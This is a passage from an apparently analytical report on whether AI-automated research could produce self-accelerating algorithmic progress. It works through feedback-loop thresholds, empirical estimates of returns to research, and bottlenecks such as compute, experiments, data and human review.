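When φ is below one, steady growth is still possible if the number of researchers keeps rising. For the growth rate to stay constant, the rise in L must exactly offset the drag from A^(φ − 1). If L grows at a rate n, this gives

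long-run growth rate of A = n / (1 − φ)

If φ is one half, a research workforce growing by 4 per cent a year supports growth in ideas of about 8 per cent a year. If the workforce stops growing, ideas can't keep growing exponentially.

In this model, a one-off gain in research productivity can greatly increase the stock of ideas, but it raises the growth rate only temporarily. If φ is one half and a new tool permanently doubles every researcher's productivity, growth speeds up and then returns to its old rate, leaving the stock of ideas four times as large as it would have been. Aghion and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about automation. If AI takes over a fixed set of research tasks while people remain essential for the rest, and φ is below one, the level of technology rises but its long-run growth rate doesn't. The growth rate does rise if AI takes over a constant fraction of the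 remaining tasks every year, because a fixed number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a growing workforce.

### The loop through AI capability

Jones's equation treats research effort as something that comes from outside. With AI, part of the effort depends on past research, because better algorithms produce more capable models and more capable models do more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues add this path to the equation. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration uses four elasticities:

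- φ, the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing algorithmic efficiency
- λ, the elasticity of new improvements with respect to research effort
- u, the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability
- v, the elasticity of AI capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency

Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent while the numbers of people and chips stay the same. This changes the flow of new improvements directly by φ per cent, as in Jones's equation. It also raises capability by v per cent, which raises research effort by uv per cent and the flow of new improvements by a further λuv per cent. The total effect is φ + λuv per cent.

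The growth rate of efficiency is the flow of new improvements divided by existing efficiency. It rises only if the flow grows by more than the 1 per cent that efficiency itself has grown:

φ + λuv > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides gives

λuv > 1 − φ

If φ is below one, so that the direct effect alone doesn't cause acceleration, both sides can be divided by 1 − φ:

λ / (1 − φ) × u × v > 1

The first factor is the return to research, and the whole product is the loop strength. Acceleration therefore requires that

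return to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research, λ / (1 − φ), can be estimated without knowing λ and φ separately. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the flow of new improvements must grow at the same rate. The growth rate of that flow is λ times the growth rate of research effort plus φ times the growth rate of efficiency, so the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort equals λ / (1 − φ). If research effort has long grown by 10 per cent a year and efficiency by 5 per cent, the return to research is about one half. This estimate is exact only while growth is steady, so it becomes less reliable if AI begins to change the pace.

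Suppose, as an invented example, that φ, λ and u × v are all one half. The return to research is then one, and the loop strength is 0.5. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by 0.75 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent without AI. AI has made past research considerably more helpful, but with staff and chips fixed, each doubling of efficiency still takes 19 per cent longer than the last.

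If u × v rises to 1.2, the loop strength is also 1.2, and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. At that rate, it would take ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, to halve the doubling time. Crossing the threshold makes the growth rate rise instead of fall, but just above the threshold it rises slowly.

The condition also applies only to algorithmic efficiency at the time it is measured. Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons why a loop could be above the threshold for a time and then fall below it, producing what they call a "growth spurt". Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute use to almost zero would nearly double overall efficiency, but further improvements to it would then have little effect. Progress would stall unless AI also learned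 to improve the other process.

Faster growth in efficiency may also speed up AI's progress in only some abilities, because the loop requires only those that help to find better algorithms. Models could rapidly get better at tasks that a program can check, such as optimising code, while a shortage of suitable data held back their practical judgment. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

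### What a loop below the threshold does

A loop below the threshold can't keep growth accelerating by itself, but it magnifies growth that comes from elsewhere. Let x be the growth in research effort that comes from outside the loop, for instance from more staff, more experimental compute and larger training runs. In the long run, research effort grows at x plus u × v times the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency grows at the return to research times the growth of effort. Putting the two together gives

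growth of efficiency = return to research × x + loop strength × growth of efficiency

and therefore

growth of efficiency = return to research × x / (1 − loop strength)

Without the loop, growth would equal the return to research times x. The loop multiplies this by 1 / (1 − loop strength), because each gain produces another, smaller gain. With a loop strength of 0.5, an initial gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. These further gains add up to 1, so the total is 2.

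The multiplier applies to the growth rate, so doubling the multiplier squares the factor by which efficiency grows each year. The next table assumes efficiency would triple every year without the loop.

| Loop strength | Long-run growth rate multiplied by | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.9-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9-fold |
| 0.8 | 5 | 243-fold |

These figures are calculated from the model and hold only in the long run, if elasticities stay constant and outside inputs keep growing at the same rate. The last row mostly shows how sensitive the formula is near the threshold, where a small error in the loop strength changes the result enormously. Applying the multiplier to today's measured growth without adjustment would count any contribution from the loop twice, because that growth already includes it.

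Growth may take years to reach its long-run rate. In the invented example, φ, λ and u × v are all one half. If the loop starts working in a field where efficiency had been tripling every year, then after two years efficiency is growing 5.2-fold a year, and after four years 7.2-fold. The rate only gradually approaches ninefold. AI progress would accelerate during those years, and AI would be the cause. But the loop is well below the threshold, so the acceleration would end even if nothing went wrong.

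The difference becomes clear if the outside inputs, researchers and chips, stop growing. In the same example, if they stop when efficiency is growing ninefold a year, growth slows to about 2.8-fold a year after two years and 1.4-fold after ten. Efficiency keeps rising with AI's help, but its growth rate falls towards zero. A loop above the threshold would keep speeding up even then, as long as its elasticities stayed the same.

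### Why delay matters

A gain in capability takes time to speed up research, though the discussion so far has assumed that it helps immediately. Developers have to test a new model, deploy it and learn to use it, and many of the improvements it helps them find require another training run. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes this delay in its model, measured from the gain in capability to the resulting increase in research productivity, and uses half a year as an illustrative value.

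The model's measure of feedback is a "reproduction number", similar to that of an epidemic. It compares how much a small gain in capability helps later research with how much harder that gain makes further progress. If we measure capability by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the reproduction number equals the loop strength. It doesn't depend on the delay, so shortening the development cycle alone can't move a loop across the threshold.

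The delay does control how fast progress accelerates above the threshold. Each trip round the loop can multiply a small lead by at most the reproduction number, no matter how much research the laboratory does in the meantime. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the lead can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 in a year. Cutting the delay to three months raises that limit to a factor of about five.

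A fixed delay also rules out a Type II explosion, provided that φ is no higher than one. If research today depends on the models of six months ago, the AI contribution for the next six months is already settled and finite. Efficiency therefore stays finite during those six months, and the same reasoning applies to each six-month period after that. Growth can still accelerate without limit, but only as a Type I explosion. The infinite values in the simpler equations come partly from assuming that improvements feed back instantly.

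Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate how much delay can matter, though not as evidence about AI. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, just above the threshold at which the reaction could sustain itself. Most neutrons appear at once when an atom splits, but about 0.6 per cent appear later, and without these the reaction would have died out. Because of this delay, the reaction took two minutes to double. With the same multiplication from immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

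AI research also has faster and slower routes. A correction to training code may help the next run within days, while a new model design may need months of training before it helps. A laboratory that needs the slow routes to pass the threshold could still accelerate only slowly. If the fast routes became strong enough to pass it on their own, the same laboratory could speed up much more abruptly.

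Below the threshold, a fixed delay postpones the faster pace but doesn't change the long-run multiplier. When growth is steady, last year's models improve at the same rate as this year's, so the growth rate doesn't depend on which ones researchers use.

The speed of progress is a poor guide to which side of the threshold a laboratory is on. A loop just above the threshold may look like ordinary progress for years if its delay is long, and heavy spending can produce rapid progress even when the loop is weak. One simulation in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* keeps the reproduction number below one throughout. Without feedback, capability gets halfway to the limit of current research methods in 24 years and four-fifths of the way in 96. Weak feedback shortens these times to about 21 and 74 years. The paper's parameters are illustrative and the dates are not forecasts, but the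 model implies that feedback too weak to sustain itself saves little time at first and much more later, because its effects accumulate.

### Less work or less time

An improvement can arrive sooner without taking less work. Sunehag distinguishes the two, and counts progress as recursive self-improvement only if each successor makes a comparable further improvement with less work. If a laboratory's people and chips stay fixed, the laboratory does the same amount of work every month, so a doubling of efficiency takes less time exactly when it takes less work. Sunehag's test then agrees with the threshold condition, if a "comparable" improvement means an equal percentage gain.

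The answers differ when the supply of work grows. If each doubling of efficiency needs 40 per cent more work than the last, but the laboratory can do twice as much work per month for each new one, every doubling takes less time than the one before. Sunehag suggests that something similar may be happening across the field, as more people and agents produce material that can help to train later models. GitHub, the largest host of shared software, recorded 7.38 billion saved changes to code in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier.

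Sunehag also counts human and machine work separately, because AI often reduces one while increasing the other. If people and machines can work at the same time, an improvement takes at least as long as the slower of the two kinds of work. Suppose it needs 1,000 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of machine work, and the laboratory can supply 100 human hours and 2,000 machine hours a day. The human work takes ten days and the machine work takes five, so the improvement takes at least ten days.

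A better model might cut the human work to 400 hours while raising the machine work to 16,000. The people would then need four days and the machines would need eight, so the minimum time would fall from ten days to eight even though the machines do 60 per cent more work. Because machine work is now the limit, cutting the human work further, even to zero, would save no more time unless the laboratory also added chips or found a way to use fewer machine hours.

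## How quickly do improvements to AI get harder to find?

The strength of the feedback loop depends partly on the return to research, which in turn depends on how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. Past discoveries can make new ones easier to find. For example, residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a neural network, came from work on image recognition and later became part of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. But researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, and some kinds of improvement run out. Kernels that already run near the hardware's peak speed, for instance, can't get much faster. The exponent φ in Jones's research equation represents the net effect, and theory alone can't determine its value.

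### The record outside AI

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compares the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. Steady growth took more and more researchers, whereas a constant number would have been enough if ideas had stayed equally easy to find. For example, doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

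For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), productivity in their data grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research input grew by 5.15 per cent.

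Bloom and colleagues measured how much each researcher's contribution to growth falls when the technology improves by 1 per cent. They estimated a fall of about 3.1 per cent for the whole economy and 0.2 per cent for chips. To keep growing at the same rate, the economy therefore needs 8.6 times as many researchers after productivity doubles, while the chip industry needs only 15 per cent more after chip density doubles. After 21 doublings of chip density, the industry needs about 18 times as many researchers as it started with.

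These figures assume that twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas at any given time, so the difficulty equals 1 − φ and the return to research is its inverse. For the whole economy, φ is −2.1 and the return is 0.32. For chips, φ is 0.8 and the return is 5. Earlier research thus made later researchers more productive in chips, which is dynamic complementarity, but less productive in the wider economy. Part of the contrast comes from the units. Chip density rose more than a millionfold over the period and productivity only about 2.5-fold, so a 1 per cent gain in density is a much smaller achievement than a 1 per cent gain in productivity.

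Erdil and colleagues doubt that the economy-wide data support a precise estimate. Productivity and research input rose together so closely that 66 yearly observations are only about as informative as three for separating their effects. Statistically, the data can't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. In that case, steady growth alongside a growing research workforce would not be evidence that ideas were getting harder to find. The figure of 3.1 therefore depends on having other reasons to believe that research raises productivity.

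### Chess engines and other software

Chess software provides better data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues converted its rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computing time, and measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day. This gave them 255 observations of progress. Tests and progress also didn't rise together, as research and productivity had.

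In the best-fitting model, doubling the number of tests raised the growth rate of efficiency by about 31 per cent, and doubling efficiency lowered that growth rate by about 28 per cent. The return to research was 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be one. The estimate of φ was about 0.52, close to its value in the square-root example, which means that past improvements made each test more productive, but not by enough to sustain the growth rate without more tests.

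Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use this work to put the difficulty at about 1 for software, between the values for chips and the whole economy. The Stockfish estimate corresponds to 1.2 on the same scale, but it measures effort mainly by counting computer tests, so it may not apply to human researchers. Cause and effect could also be reversed if contributors run more tests when improvements seem easier to find.

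Erdil and colleagues also estimated returns of 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. For programs that solve logical puzzles called SAT problems, the estimate was 3.5. These figures are much weaker evidence, because each combines a single average rate of progress with a count of authors publishing in the field, and the 90 per cent ranges for all but the SAT programs include 1.

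Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the method to language models. Measuring effort by the number of published papers, they again found central estimates of the return above one, which means a difficulty below one. They then used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025, when its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, which gives a return of 0.96.

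A common simplification of full automation assumes that AI does all the research and that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research effort, for instance because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The loop strength then equals the return to research, which is why a return of one matters here. Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, based on estimates of this return, that automated research might sustain an acceleration without more chips. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), they also thought the estimates for language models might be too low, because those estimates assumed that efficiency only tripled each year.

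### How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing

Researchers don't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate how much of the improvement in AI models came from extra training compute and attribute the rest to better methods. Errors in the data on compute or capability therefore cause errors in the estimate of efficiency.

The threefold figure covers only pre-training and comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which examined about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried to cover more of the training process in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues report that paper's result as 3.5-fold for all of training, but Epoch AI lists it as threefold and mostly about pre-training, because developers publish little about the compute they use after pre-training.

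*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an estimate based on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a given score on a science test. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the estimated gain is about 3.2-fold a year. This reflects the cost of running a model, which can fall even if training doesn't improve.

The tenfold figure is a judgment by Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's 2026 essay, and it covers all of training. Ho took into account post-training and several higher estimates, including one from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

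| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Training, mostly pre-training | 3- to 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Running open models | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training, mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
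| Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since some are 95 per cent intervals, Ho's is an 80 per cent interval and the one from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* spans different families of models. They are wide partly because few models reach the same capability with reliably known amounts of compute. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that difference were a month of progress, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or 244 millionfold. More likely, the two companies were using methods of different quality.

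The statistical models often assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports an argument by Whitfill that correcting this could show that the true growth rate is as much as nine times lower than the estimate in one of Ho's papers. Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress if developers tune their models to the tests.

### From two growth rates to a return

When growth is steady, the return to research is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use the estimate that efficiency grows threefold a year, and assume that research staff and experimental compute each grow about threefold a year too. The return is therefore about one, because efficiency and effort double at about the same rate.

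In principle, Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of research spending. A company that wants the most research for its money will shift spending between inputs until another dollar adds the same amount of research whichever input it is spent on. The spending shares then equal the elasticities. Outsiders don't know these shares, but the weights make no difference if staff and experimental compute grow at the same rate.

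The next table applies the same calculation to other growth rates.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return if effort grows 2-fold | If effort grows 3-fold | If effort grows 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Tenfold growth in efficiency would roughly double Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. For the loop to reach the threshold, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency must raise research effort by 1 per cent if the return is one, but a rise of less than half a per cent is enough if the return is 2.1.

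Faster growth in research effort would lower the return. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the inference compute that runs AI systems for research, because they don't know its share of spending. They cite a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If inference accounts for a tenth of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year while the other inputs triple, research effort grows about 4.3-fold. If efficiency still triples, the return is then only 0.76.

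That example combines a recent growth rate for effort with an older one for efficiency. If AI agents have already sped up the search for better methods, efficiency may now be growing faster than the older rate. The ratio is also reliable only while growth is steady, and the error can be large. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, which suggests a return of 2.4, almost three times the 0.825 that Erdil and colleagues obtained from the full record.

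The choice of whose effort to count can matter even more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts staff growth at about 140 per cent a year at AI laboratories, but only 23 per cent for research and engineering staff across the sector. If staff were the only input and efficiency tripled every year, the return would be about 1.3 using the first figure and 5.3 using the second. Laboratories use outside ideas, so counting only their staff probably makes the return look too low. But an outside idea may not work at the scale of the largest models, which is a reason not to count every researcher in the field equally.

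### Progress that depends on scale

All of these estimates of returns assume that growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests this with small models trained using old and new methods at different amounts of compute. It compares the modern Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. According to Epoch AI's summary of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, even though the methods stayed the same.

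If this pattern continues up to 10^23 calculations, the total gain from the methods studied exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from two changes, the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a later rebalancing of model size against training data. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated the Transformer's contribution at about sevenfold, or a fifth of nine years' progress on a logarithmic scale.

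The finding suggests that a rising efficiency estimate can reflect larger training runs as well as new discoveries. Developers found two very good ideas and gained more from them each time they bought more chips. The measured return to research therefore includes gains that came from compute, and new ideas may be harder to find than the rapid growth in efficiency implies.

This would weaken the feedback whenever training compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the results of Gundlach and colleagues as yearly gains of about 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold for the largest models. If research effort triples every year, the returns to research effort are about 0.4 at small scale and 0.8 for the largest models. Even the higher estimate comes from a period when the largest training runs kept growing.

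Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute) × training compute

Better methods raise capability only until compute becomes the limiting factor. After that, even a highly capable automated researcher can't improve the model without a larger training run.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reason to doubt that the limit is so rigid. Developers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems could look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. Past progress then wouldn't show how productive research under fixed compute could be.

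The experiments used at most about 10^18 calculations, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. They didn't cover post-training, and the estimate of how much better data contributed comes from earlier research. The experiments are good evidence that some important gains depend on scale, but weaker evidence of how much of today's progress depends on it.

### Better data

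Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the progress researchers attribute to algorithms comes from better training data. In Epoch AI's summary of the argument, developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and often AI-generated material aimed at the tasks they want models to do. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

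Distillation shows how data can make training look much more efficient than it is. DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97 per cent of the original's capability with about 3 per cent of its training compute. That looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but the usual calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation probably can't explain all of the apparent progress, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find rapid progress.

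If Millidge is right, the usual measures of research effort omit an important input, data. Suppose efficiency and the measured inputs both triple every year, but spending on data, a fifth of the total, grows tenfold. Total effort then grows about 3.8-fold a year, and the return to research effort falls from one to about 0.8. That return would also be a poor guide to a feedback loop in which AI systems wrote better algorithms but people still had to supply the data.

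Better data could instead strengthen the feedback, since AI systems already help produce it. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could keep helping to produce better post-training data, but that filtering pre-training text probably gives a one-time gain. Epoch AI notes that models improved considerably in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than methods that help only at scale. Progress from better data might continue with a fixed number of chips, at least for tasks where a program can check the answers.

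## Which scarce inputs can weaken the feedback?

The strength of the loop also depends on how much more research a laboratory can do when its AI systems improve. Research needs labour, experiments and judgement together, and AI supplies some of them better than others. If one of them stays scarce, further improvements in AI add less and less to research effort. The loop can then weaken even if new ideas don't get harder to find.

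How fast the feedback weakens depends on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure by the *elasticity of substitution*. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. If a laboratory minimises the cost of doing the same research by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If it can't change the mix, the elasticity is zero. Inputs are complements when the elasticity is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

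As an example, take a laboratory that starts with one unit of AI-assisted labour and one unit of experimental compute, which matter equally. Economists often combine two such inputs with this formula, where σ is the elasticity of substitution:

research effort = (½ × labour^r + ½ × compute^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1) / σ

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute). As the elasticity approaches one, the formula tends to √(labour × compute). The table shows what happens if AI multiplies labour while compute stays fixed.

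| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Upper limit | Effect of 1% more labour after the tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 1.98-fold | 2-fold | 0.09% |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | None | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 30-fold | None | 0.76% |

At the start, 1 per cent more labour raises research effort by 0.5 per cent in every row. At an elasticity of 0.5, the tenfold rise reduces that gain to about 0.09 per cent. Loop strength falls in the same proportion, so a loop of strength 2, well above the threshold, would drop to about 0.36.

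Complementarity between inputs at one moment can therefore limit complementarity over time. After the tenfold rise, an extra unit of labour adds a thirtieth of what it added before, so earlier spending on AI has lowered the return on later spending on labour. But it has raised the return on later spending on chips, because an extra unit of compute adds 3.3 times as much as before. This dynamic complementarity between AI and chips speeds up research only if the laboratory can get more chips.

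### Do experiments limit research?

Researchers can sometimes save compute by choosing experiments more carefully or trying ideas in small runs, but they eventually need compute to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace compute at AI companies. Their model assumes that AI systems can do everything human researchers do, while the number of chips stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above one, progress explodes when the return to research exceeds one. If the elasticity is below one, research effort hits a ceiling, and an explosion requires φ to be above one. But if φ were above one, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

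Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. They compared this change with the growth in compute per employee, allowing for permanent differences between the companies. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make labour and compute easy substitutes.

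Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, based on its research compute divided by its training compute. The largest training runs had grown enormously, so an experiment close to that size needed far more compute in 2024 than in 2014. Although each calculation had become cheaper, each of these experiments had become more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if labour couldn't replace experiments. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

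| Version of the analysis | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Correction for other influences on wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every version. But in the last row, even the raw-compute estimate is below one, which would make the inputs complements.

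The data are too weak to show which definition is right. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. More seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that the news outlet The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. With a fixed ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data contain no variation in the input the second estimate is about. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation's close fit to the data means little.

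Later estimates suggest a very different ratio. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that had published accounts before listing their shares. Final runs took about 23 per cent of this spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, generating data and training models that the companies never released. Using the wrong ratio would not have affected Whitfill and Wu's estimates if OpenAI's ratio had been the same every year, but it could have distorted both if the ratio changed over time.

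Heavy spending on experiments shows that AI companies value them, but not whether labour could replace them. Even if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly one, a large compute share of research spending weakens the loop. Ho and Whitfill estimated in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that this share is about two-thirds. With an elasticity of one, 1 per cent more labour then raises research effort by only about a third of a per cent. If the supply of chips is fixed, this cuts the loop strength under full automation to a third of the return to research, which puts all of their estimates below the threshold.

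Ho and Whitfill think experiments would help more than further analysis of existing data. One experiment could assign compute budgets to researchers at random and measure how much their discoveries depend on compute. Others could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and measure how much progress comes from data when the algorithms stay the same. Testing at the scale of the largest models would require a training run that few organisations can afford.

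Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to reduce the cost. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper, but their answers may not reveal much about the elasticity. In the equal-weights example, doubling labour raises research effort 1.33-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.46-fold at an elasticity of 2. Few managers could tell these apart, so the survey questions would need to cover much larger changes.

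### Could better algorithms supply more experiments?

Small differences in the elasticity have large effects when labour is abundant. In the equal-weights example, unlimited labour multiplies research effort by 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, about 6 at 0.71, 32 at 0.83 and about 1,000 at 0.91. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, reports estimates of about 0.45 to 0.87 from the wider economy. He thinks the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, partly because the economic estimates describe what happens when companies hire more workers, not smarter or faster ones. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands.

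Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, and twice as many AI researchers. With both inputs doubled, research effort doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution, and the ceiling disappears.

Whitfill and Wu's second definition leads to the opposite conclusion. Better algorithms make experiments more powerful, but also the largest training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can't run any more experiments close to the size of those runs. The disagreement is over whether small experiments can predict what will work at full scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run, so at least one major discovery would have looked less impressive in a small test.

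Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments have been getting scarcer for a decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is evidence that progress doesn't strictly require such experiments. But it doesn't show that progress would continue with a fixed supply of chips, since total compute and research staff were growing quickly over the same period.

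Any ceiling also depends on how much labour and compute each matter today, as a commenter on Davidson's essay points out. The twofold limit assumes they matter equally. If labour accounted for 90 per cent of the effect, unlimited labour could raise research effort tenfold at the same elasticity of 0.5. If it accounted for a third, as Ho and Whitfill's spending estimate suggests, the limit would be only 1.5-fold.

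### Work that AI can't do

People's work can also be a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) treats research in any field as a set of complementary tasks. How much AI speeds up the field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

Many of his examples use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. At that elasticity, if machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast. The machines' work then costs almost nothing, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other tasks instead of two-thirds of it, and get 1.5 times as much of them done. Another factor of 1.5 comes from the machine tasks no longer limiting progress. If AI does only half of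 the machine tasks, and the rest depend on equipment such as microscopes, progress becomes at most 1.44 times as fast.

Widening the range of tasks that AI can do has a much larger effect. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of the tasks people do now, progress could be at most four times as fast. If they took over 90 per cent, the limit would be 225 times. For progress to be ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of people's current tasks, however good it was at them.

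The evidence for an elasticity of 0.5 is indirect, because it comes from comparing research teams with different people rather than different machines. An earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones made that comparison across hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and its typical estimate was about this low. Jones also notes that a computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics, his own field, hasn't sped up to match. He expects weaker limits in fields such as software design, where almost every task is cognitive. AI research is only partly like this, because so much of it depends on experiments.

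The tasks that AI leaves to people include deciding what to try, since AI agents still have weak research judgement, and reviewing the results. Review can become scarcer as AI improves, because there is more to check. Suppose a laboratory's staff can review 100 results a week and its AI systems produce 1,000. If nobody can safely use a result without a review, the other 900 add nothing, and a system that produced 10,000 would be no more useful. A system that could reliably check its own work would be far more valuable, because it would remove the bottleneck.

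### Data and chip supply

A shortage of data would weaken a different part of the loop, because better algorithms would raise capability less if there were too little suitable material to train on, however much research effort AI added. But better algorithms can also reduce the amount of data needed. Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that most algorithmic progress has had this effect, which would make data less likely to become a bottleneck. This is less reassuring if Millidge is right that much of the apparent algorithmic progress came from better data.

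Chips limit research in two ways, because both AI researchers and experiments run on them. Suppose that a laboratory with a fixed number of chips gives half to AI researchers and half to experiments, and that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. If the AI researchers become 100 times as efficient, the laboratory does best to give them only 9 per cent of the chips. Research effort then rises 3.3-fold, and it could rise no more than fourfold even if the researchers were infinitely efficient.

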